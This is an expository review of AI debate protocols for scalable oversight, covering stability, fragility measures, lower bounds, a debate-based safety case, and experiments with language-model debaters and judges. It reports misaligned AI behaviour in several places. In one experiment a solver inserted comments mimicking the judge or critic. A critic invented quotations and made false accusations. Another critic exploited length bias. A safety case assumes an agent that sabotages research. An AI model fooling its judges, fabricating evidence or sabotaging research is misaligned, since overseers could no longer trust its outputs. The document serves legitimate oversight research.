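Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover–estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in July 2026 to correct an error in their definition of stability, the opposite of fragility. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In earlier protocols, Bob instead had to find the mistake in Alice's argument.

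A debate runs like this:

1. Alice says whether the opening claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A random draw turns his probability into "true" or "false", and Alice gets a small reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, which settle it under an agreed rule such as "all must hold" or "most must hold".
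3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims. A second draw picks one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
4. If Alice said Bob's earlier probability was too low, she scores the verdict minus that probability. If she said it was too high, she scores the probability minus the verdict.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for it. After the last split, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the human to judge, so she can't adapt it to her position.

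Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the scores count for more in later rounds.

Suppose Bob gives a true claim a 20% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and offers three true subclaims, of which at least two must hold. If Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance, independently of the others, the claim comes out true about 97% of the time, which is inconsistent with his 20%, and Alice scores 0.77 on average. To stay consistent, he must make at least two subclaims false in 80% of his combinations, so at least one subclaim gets a probability of 47% or less. Alice picks that one, and Bob must then either change his mind at a later split, which loses him points, or keep doubting something true until a human confirms it.

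### Why a hidden flaw stops paying

Now suppose Alice's claim is false. She splits it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the claim has no chance of being true and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be false. On this account, each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true.

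Bob's two statements are consistent because the claim is false in every combination he allows. He couldn't have made them consistent by giving ten separate probabilities. If the subclaims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, and Alice could gain by saying that his 0% was too low.

Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether the 90% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, nine times out of ten she has picked a true subclaim and scores 0.1, but one time in ten she has picked the false one and loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. The same applies if she claims that RSA-2048 is prime, because she doesn't know which range contains a factor any better than Bob does.

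If Alice did know which subclaim was false, she could pick it, say that 90% was too high, and score 0.9. Bob therefore needs to know roughly as much as she does, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let him consult her strategy while he works out his probabilities. They prove that for any strategy she adopts, he has one whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth.

Their proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeated correction. He starts by treating all combinations as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a way to tell his probabilities from the right answers, the construction shifts them to remove it. The number of shifts needed is limited, so the finished Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. But nobody can carry out the construction, because each shift uses the right answers, which are unknown. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it would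 still have to be found by training.

The number of combinations also limits how finely Alice can split a claim. The bound on Bob's workload contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99. A cleverer method might need less work, but the current protocol suits splits into a small number of subclaims.

### Blanket doubt

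Bob can spread doubt in the same way against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. Bob insists that the claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, but says he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice correctly says that 90% is too low, but it is too low by only ten percentage points. At the next split, Bob spreads those ten points over ten more subclaims, and at the split after that, he spreads one point over another ten. When a human finally confirms that the chosen subclaim is true, Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

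Multiplying the scores by a fixed number ρ in each round makes up for some of this. If ρ is 4 and there are three splits, the final judgement counts in full and the opening reward is 1/256, or about 0.0039. An honest Bob would give Alice that reward. If he lies, he withholds it and loses only 0.001 at the end. Bob therefore gains by doubting everything, even though Alice's claim is true and she answers everything correctly.

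Stability is the condition that prevents this. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε. "All ten must hold" has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each subclaim can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. With a ρ of 4, Bob's error can't shrink by more than a factor of four at each split if he stays consistent, and the scores grow by the same factor:

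| | All ten subclaims must hold | Each split has a ρ of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's error on the opening claim | 100 points | 100 points |
| After one split | 10 points | At least 25 points |
| After two splits | 1 point | At least 6.3 points |
| After three splits | 0.1 points | At least 1.6 points |
| What Bob loses at the final judgement | 0.001 | At least 0.016 |
| What honesty would have cost him | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |

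Bob does worse by lying than by being honest in the right-hand column. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this for any mixture of lying and telling the truth, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly.

The corrected definition limits the chance of error in each subclaim separately and makes no assumption about whether the errors occur together. Suppose 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, a majority is enough, and each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the 17 errors needed to overturn the majority will occur less than once in a thousand cases. But Bob could claim that there is a 39% chance that 17 randomly chosen supporting papers are all wrong, and that otherwise none are. Each paper would still have a 10% chance of being wrong, but the majority would fail 39% of the time.

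An honest Alice needs stability to win, but Bob doesn't need it to defeat a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety. If Alice has no stable argument, her average score falls below what an honest prover with a stable one would get, so the people running the training can see that the training hasn't worked.

Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each subclaim and taking a majority vote. If five independent sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time, but that falls back to 90% if all five copied the same press release. The protocol doesn't check independence, so somebody has to establish it another way, and a mistake in doing so affects safety.

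Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. Irving explains that without this requirement, one could rewrite any problem algebraically so that it always had plenty of independent evidence. That evidence would be useless in a debate because Alice couldn't work out what it was.

### Checking for fragility directly

A protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 does without Bob's probabilities. Alice gives a yes-or-no answer to the opening question, and everyone agrees in advance on a simple rule for combining the answers to subquestions. The designer also chooses a limit ρ on fragility and a number of levels d. At each level:

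1. **Split.** Alice breaks the current question into q subquestions and answers each one.
2. **Consistency check.** If her answers don't yield the answer she is defending under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. **Sensitivity check.** Bob calculates how fragile the argument is, using a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. **Sampling.** Otherwise, Bob picks one subquestion at random, with weights that come from the same calculation. Alice must defend her answer to it at the next level.

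After d levels a human answers the last subquestion. Alice wins if the human agrees with her and loses otherwise.

The subquestions must also settle the original question in a way people can easily verify. Alice can't list papers without explaining how they relate to her claim. The rule may reject a correct split because it is too hard to verify, and Alice then loses.

To see how the measure works, take Alice's list of answers and consider which of them would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. Any set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if you changed all of them is a *sensitive block*. Give each block B a weight w(B) that isn't negative, so that for every answer, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to no more than 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight you can achieve:

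maximise Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks B,
subject to w(B) ≥ 0 for each B, and Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i, for each answer i.

This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all sums. A high total means that a liar has many places to hide the errors and doesn't have to use any one answer often. This total is the ρ in the definition of stability.

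Every linear program has a twin, called its dual, with the same solution value. Here the dual gives each answer i a score tᵢ, which we can think of as how much attention it deserves:

minimise Σ tᵢ over all answers i,
subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for each i, and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the answers in B, for each sensitive block B.

Bob uses these scores as his sampling weights. He picks answer i with probability tᵢ divided by the total of all the scores.

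### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so her conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the assumption. Bob can give each of the 66 a score of 1/17 and the other 33 a score of 0. Any sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its scores add to at least 1, as the dual requires. The scores of all 99 papers add to 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

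If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one mistake would reverse the conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a score of 1 and the measure is 50. An argument whose subclaims must all hold is fragile in the same way, and its measure is the number of subclaims.

| Alice's argument | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | Measure | Chance that Bob's pick is wrong if the conclusion is false |
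|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |
| 66 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 60 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 11 | 5.5 | At least 18% |
| 50 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 support it, and all must | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

With a limit of 4, only the arguments in the top two rows pass.

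Bob should pick evenly among the supporting papers in these examples because they all matter equally, but in other arguments he should pick the parts that matter most more often. Suppose a claim holds if a document is genuine and at least two of three witnesses are truthful, and Alice says yes to all four. A forged document is enough to make the claim fail, so the document gets a score of 1. Two witnesses must be lying for the claim to fail, so each witness gets a score of ½. The scores add up to a measure of 2.5, and Bob picks the document 40% of the time and each witness 20% of the time. Whether the document is forged or two witnesses are lying, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false answer. If he picked evenly among the four, he would have only a 25% chance of picking a forged document.

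### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and passes both checks. At least one of her answers to the subquestions must be wrong, because correct answers would have yielded the correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong ones would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block, and their scores add up to at least 1. The scores of all the answers add up to at most ρ, because the argument passed the sensitivity check. Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer is therefore at least 1/ρ.

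If Bob picks a wrong answer, Alice is defending a false answer at the next level too, and the same reasoning applies. He has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer at each level, so he has at least a ρ⁻ᵈ chance of doing so at all d levels. If he does, the human disagrees with Alice, and she loses.

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, Alice has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing a debate about a false claim. That is low, but the judge can hold many debates about the same claim and reject it if Alice loses any of them. After 191 debates, the judge has at least a 95% chance of rejecting a false claim. Each debate needs one human answer, for a total of 191. Checking everything, with 99 subquestions per question at each of three levels, would take 99³ = 970,299 human answers.

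Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, not which answer is wrong, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her. If he does know which answer is wrong, he can pick it deliberately. This doesn't harm an honest Alice, since she can correctly answer whatever he picks.

The limit on levels matters as much as the limit on sensitivity. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for hiding a flaw splits each claim into two parts that must both hold. Such a split has a sensitivity measure of only 2, so it passes the sensitivity limit. But after twenty levels, Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie would be 1 in 1,048,576, no better than picking one of the resulting claims at random. With a limit of three levels, Alice has to reach questions that a human can answer before she has split her argument into more than a few pieces.

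Prover–estimator debate works for the same class of stable problems, but Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger because it covers each question separately, while prover–estimator debate's holds only on average over many questions. Bob's strategy in their protocol is also the same whatever Alice does. In prover–estimator debate, his best strategy depends on hers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

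The guarantee assumes that the human's answer to the last question is always right. If the human makes a random mistake 1% of the time, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The judge could allow her a few losses, but would then need more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one. More debates won't help if people consistently get certain questions wrong.

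### A valid argument that loses

The consistency check tests logical admissibility, which means whether the conclusion follows from what it relies on. "Fifty of the 99 papers support the assumption, so a majority do" passes, while "forty of the 99 support it, so a majority do" fails.

The sensitivity check determines whether the rules allow an argument. The argument from fifty papers is valid, and all its premises may be true, but the rules bar it because checking it would take more work than the judge can do. A designer with more resources for checking could set ρ at 50 and accept the same argument. With three levels, that would lower the guaranteed chance of catching a lie from 1 in 64 to 1 in 125,000.

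So if exactly fifty papers support the assumption, an honest Alice loses at once. She could exaggerate instead. Suppose there is only one level of splitting, and she says that 66 papers support it. She is then wrong about 16 of them, and Bob has a 24% chance of picking one. If she instead defends the false answer and says that only 33 papers support the assumption, she is wrong about 17, and Bob's chance is 26%. Exaggerating works about equally well for the true answer and the false one, and honesty works worse than either. In a long series of debates, she would almost certainly lose with either exaggeration.

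On questions like this, the judge learns almost nothing about the truth from the outcome. A loss at the sensitivity check should therefore count as "no answer" rather than "false". A judge who records only wins and losses would treat true claims with fragile support as false. The judge in Prakken's court made a similar distinction by excluding the late laboratory report without deciding whether its findings were correct.

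How many valid arguments this rules out depends on how people normally support the type of claim being debated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect scientific and legal claims to be fairly stable when they rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Mathematical proofs are far less stable, because every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the rest.

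Many arguments mix the two. A research result may rest on twenty experiments that all used the same software. A bug in that software could overturn all twenty results, even though they look like a comfortable majority. Alice would have to either include "the software works" as a subclaim that must hold, which raises the measure, or find results that don't depend on the software.

Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying we should be suspicious of any argument that depends on a series of fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them changed. Such fragility is a good reason not to rely on an argument, but it doesn't make the conclusion false. Close elections and narrow court rulings are fragile in the same way, and they still have a correct result.

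Barnes made a related objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the obfuscated arguments problem is, because the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Some of the honest arguments in those examples were fragile, such as the one that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so a rule against fragile arguments blocks them along with the dishonest ones. The experts may be able to tell quickly which parts of a long argument are sound, and Barnes would like a protocol that uses this ability.

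### Could better rules accept fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. If an argument has d levels and every split in it has a measure of at least ρ, any method of checking the argument requires a number of answers proportional to ρᵈ.

The proof treats Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees Alice's whole argument and may look up a limited number of answers at the bottom of it. The checker is more likely to look up some answers than others. If the measure of the first split is ρ, some sensitive block gets at most 1/ρ of the expected lookups. Each part of that block contains another block that gets at most 1/ρ of the lookups expected in that part, and so on down to the bottom. After d levels, this gives a set of answers that receives at most ρ⁻ᵈ of all expected lookups but would reverse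 the conclusion if they were all different. A checker who looks up m answers therefore has at most an m × ρ⁻ᵈ chance of seeing any of them, and can't tell a true conclusion from a false one without seeing at least one.

When ρ is 4 at each of three levels, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time must look up at least 58 answers. Li and colleagues' protocol needs 191 debates for a similar guarantee, about three times as many. If ρ is 50 at each level, the minimum rises to 112,500 answers.

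These totals include the answers that Bob looks up himself. Doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out the whole argument, needs only one answer from the judge, but Bob may have to go through the entire argument to find the right question. The bound also assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. If Alice asks the same question 99 times, one answer is enough for all 99.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, meaning we can see people's answers but not how they reach them. Some results in complexity theory get past limits of this kind by using the mathematical structure of the computation. In the best known, this lets a single untrusted prover convince a judge of any true claim in PSPACE. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, since it would mean "read[ing] the code" behind people's answers. They leave open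 whether some milder assumption about human judgement would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe a similar limit in *How to Avoid Debate*, using a different approach. They remove the second debater, because debate assumes that two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. Their judge questions a single AI system about a computation that relies on human judgements or a database. They cite a proof that this can't work for every such computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check every answer.

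Their method therefore needs one of two conditions. One is that the result stays the same even if a small share ε of the answers change. The judge in their most efficient version then needs a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/ε. Chen and colleagues consider this condition natural, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right isn't very meaningful. They suggest meeting it by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with Alice's five sources, this helps only if the people don't all make the same mistake.

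The other condition is that the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, so that one false answer conflicts with many others. The judge then needs to look up only one answer, even if the argument is fragile. Chen and colleagues explain how to put a database into this form. Nobody has shown that human judgement follows such a pattern, so although the result is an exception to the black-box limit, debaters can't yet use it to avoid that limit.

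### A safety case that relies on stability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and three colleagues at UK AISI outline one for an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the company's research by producing false results. The agent works in a sealed-off datacentre for a limited period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper.

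The case has four parts: training has made the agent good at debate, such agents mostly give correct answers, continued training keeps the agent accurate while it is in use, and the few remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

Stability is an assumption in the second part. Buhl and colleagues imagine an ideal debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and asks a human judge about each one. This would take far too long, so the agent learns from debates that each follow a single path. At best, training produces a slightly inaccurate version of the ideal debate. The answers will be right only if the debate is stable, meaning that small inaccuracies don't change its outcome. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support this assumption and left the box for the evidence blank.

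They point out that when an argument is unstable, prover–estimator debate gives no answer rather than a false one. If few questions had stable arguments, the agent would be of little use, but that wouldn't make it dangerous. This holds only if the company treats a missing answer as missing and hasn't used majority votes among dependent sources to make fragile arguments look stable. For example, a majority vote among twenty experiments with the same bug could get a false research result accepted.

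Stability also doesn't stop Alice from defining the same term differently in different subclaims. Buhl and colleagues warn that she might do this, and that prover–estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, wouldn't expose it.

They also list two possible ways to relax the stability requirement. One is to convert an unstable computation into a stable one, which would require showing that both give nearly the same answers. The other is to aim for honesty instead of correctness. Li and colleagues' lower bound, which appeared more than a year later, makes the second look more promising. New rules can't make a fragile argument easy to check while human judgement remains a black box, but they might reward Alice for admitting that she has only a fragile argument.

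## What experiments with AI debaters and judges show

In prover–estimator debate, a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator estimates how likely each part is to be true. The protocol's guarantees assume that training brings both debaters close to their best play. Guan and Hou (2026) tested this assumption on language models in *When Debate Fails*, which they describe as the first complete trial of the protocol.

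### Training a prover and an estimator

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a small language model with one billion parameters. Once the debate reached a simple enough claim, a stronger AI model stood in for the human and judged whether it was true.

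Training lasted up to 100 rounds. In every round the estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). A perfect score is 0, and a constant estimate of 50% scores 0.25. In every fifth round the prover was updated by reinforcement learning, which makes moves that earned a reward more likely.

Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Training hardly changed the prover, according to a standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. Guan and Hou think a prover that never learned would have done about as well. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

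The 3-billion-parameter model's debates were poor. In one transcript, the first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator's probabilities were close to 50% at every level, although its input included the passage.

Guan and Hou's data mostly show that the debaters failed to learn, although their abstract says the debaters "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or tell the judge nothing. The prover did not change its behaviour or earn more reward, and it would have done both if it had found a way to exploit the estimator.

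They also call the failure structural rather than a result of using small models, but the limitations they list make that hard to know. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the training didn't directly reward coherent subclaims. They didn't measure obfuscation or include any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They say the results don't refute the protocol.

The experiment also left out part of the protocol's defence against hidden flaws, because the estimator gave a probability to each subclaim but not to each combination of subclaims.

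One part of the experiment accidentally rewarded a bad move. For comparison, Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 questions without letting either model learn. A few debates got a Brier score of zero, the score for a perfect estimate, because the estimator broke the rules by not giving a valid probability and the code had nothing to score. This made the average better than it should have been. The error didn't affect training, because neither model was learning. But if the same code had been used to train an estimator, the estimator's best strategy for any claim, true or false, would have been to never give a number. A designer therefore has to check the scoring program as well as the rules.

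### Why training can miss a winning strategy

Larger models might learn more, but Lechner and colleagues show that training can fail even when an honest winning strategy exists. In their setting, the debaters must work out from the verdicts alone which arguments the judge accepts.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and Alice has two possible arguments. If she uses the good one, the judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the bad one, the judge gives whichever answer Bob's reply favours. Alice doesn't know which answer is correct or which argument is good, so she picks an answer and an argument at random and sticks with them until she loses.

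If Bob always contradicts her, she wins only with the correct answer and the good argument, and she finds that pair after 1.5 losses on average. If Bob always agrees with her, there is a one in four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, in which case she wins and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

Agreeing is technically optimal if Bob wants only to minimise his worst-case losses, because in the worst case Alice is always right and he loses every debate whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses Bob could have avoided, which they call his regret. A Bob rewarded for each win would probably learn by trial and error to contradict her, at least in a game this simple, so we learn more from the example about which guarantees are worth proving than about what training will do.

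Opposition can make debaters less accurate even when both minimise regret. In another example, opposed debaters can get half the answers wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of giving correct answers, and we want an opponent because we can't assume that an AI system has that goal.

Wrong verdicts can also lead to surprisingly many mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes. In debate, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best cooperating debaters might make with a perfect judge. Because d is larger for subjects that are harder to learn, each wrong verdict can do more damage in those subjects.

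### A critic that won almost every debate

In a larger Google DeepMind experiment, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the debaters clearly did learn. One model played both a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and a critic, which attacked the solutions. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

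In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Even correct solutions were losing, so the outcome hardly depended on whether a solution was correct. With this judge, unlimited length was nearly a degenerate move type.

The team responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew as they went further over the limit. The penalty applies only to length, so a critic may make the same point more briefly. But the rule hampers honest critics, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain clearly. The team wants to find a less restrictive rule.

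With the word limits in place, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic. Rewarding the solver directly for correct answers gave 77.3%. The two-point gain over training without a critic is small and comes from only a few training runs. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without one it fell as the solver learned to fool the judge.

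The solver that trained alone did this partly by adding comments written to look like the judge's or the critic's words. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The team didn't see this in the solver that trained with a critic.

However, training didn't make the critic honest. It was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for turning the judge against the solver. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

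The team then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic now mostly bluffed. It invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. This supports Shah's point that false objections do less harm when the other side has time to answer them, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations in its replies to persuade the judge.

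### Measuring the advantage of telling the truth

Most experiments on debate measure how often the judge is right, but a useless protocol can also score well. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of "OpenTrust", in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics questions, the model they tried chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would have been right just as often, even though it would have believed a lie as readily as the truth.

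They propose comparing what an AI system gains by arguing for the true answer with what it gains by arguing for a false one. The experimenter runs the protocol twice, telling the system to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Each time, the judge gives a probability for the answer that the system argued for. If these probabilities are p(true) and p(false), the agent score difference is:

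ln p(true) − ln p(false)

For example, if the judge gives the truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying system's answer 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0. A move that convinced the judge equally well of any claim would also reduce the difference to 0.

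Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 questions with one AI judge. They used a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2:

| What the judge hears | Advantage for the true answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| One AI system that argues for an answer and takes questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but not by much. At its highest score, the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 86% on average, compared with 81% when it heard nothing. The judge did much worse when it questioned a single AI system, an arrangement called consultancy, than when it heard nothing.

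The measure may miss degenerate moves because it tests models that are instructed to argue for one side but not trained to win, and such models may never find the move that always works. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores as well as its average, but this would help only if one of the tested models happened to use the move.

### Human and AI judges

Some of the best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024 hid information from the judge. Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters and science-fiction stories, and found that human judges did better than AI judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play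 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained AI debaters on questions of this kind by having them debate themselves.

Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which is close to OpenTrust. Letting debaters quote a hidden text can also make debate look better, because the quotes give the judge evidence as well as arguments. When Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden texts in 2024, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

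*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can see everything. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, adding a critic raised a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

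In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, further rounds of argument after the first critique had no measurable effect. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, where letting the solver reply helped a weak judge. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win, so the critics may have made fewer bluffs for a reply to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, writing simultaneously for three turns of up to 100 words. The study used 507 judgments from humans and more than 75,000 from AI judges. The researchers chose the human judges so that about half began with a false general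 belief about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points after a debate, while the accuracy of those who questioned a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the people who judged debates had started below 50%, so they would have gained almost nine points by ignoring the debate and tossing a coin. Even after the debate they were wrong about two times in five, which is a lot if each wrong verdict can cause several mistakes in training.

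Pooling the votes of several judges and giving confident judges more weight helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

Results for the AI judges were mixed, but better than the study's title suggests. GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after the debate, and all the commercial models in the table were more accurate than people both before and after it. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, which left little room for improvement. When the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to hold a true general belief and the other half a false one, accuracy before the debate fell to around 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.

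### Which degenerate moves researchers have tested

These experiments cover only a few of the moves that worry debate theorists:

| Move | Tested on AI models? |
|---|---|
| Criticism of unlimited length | Yes. It won almost every debate until the team limited the number of words. |
| False objections | Partly. A weak judge fell for them, and a chance to reply helped. Nobody tried Demski's penalty. |
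| Shifting meanings | Barely. One study had a rule against them, but didn't compare it with having no rule. |
| Endless questions, repetition and delay | No. A fixed number of turns ruled them out. |
| Flaws that neither debater can find | No. |
| Blanket doubt about a true claim | No. |
| Tonk and similar connectives | No. |

The rule against shifting meanings comes from Carro and colleagues, who required each debater to keep to one general position so that the two sides couldn't end up saying the same thing in different words. None of these experiments let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, the remedy that Barnes and colleagues proposed.

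The most serious gap in the evidence concerns hidden flaws, which the newer protocols exist mainly to deal with. Most of the experiments couldn't have revealed the problem, because the debaters never split a claim into a tree of subclaims. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, for example, describes debates in one continuous transcript, with the judge assessing the whole argument. Guan and Hou's prover did split claims, but too badly to hide anything on purpose. They recommend making the final rulings reliable first, then getting coherent subclaims and a well-calibrated estimator, and only then testing hidden flaws.

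Factoring would make a good test of the rules. An experimenter could multiply two large primes, keep the primes secret, and have a dishonest prover argue that the product is prime. Each time the debaters split the range of possible factors, the experimenter would know which part contained a factor, even though neither debater could work it out. Researchers could use the same numbers under any set of rules and compare how often the false claim wins under each.
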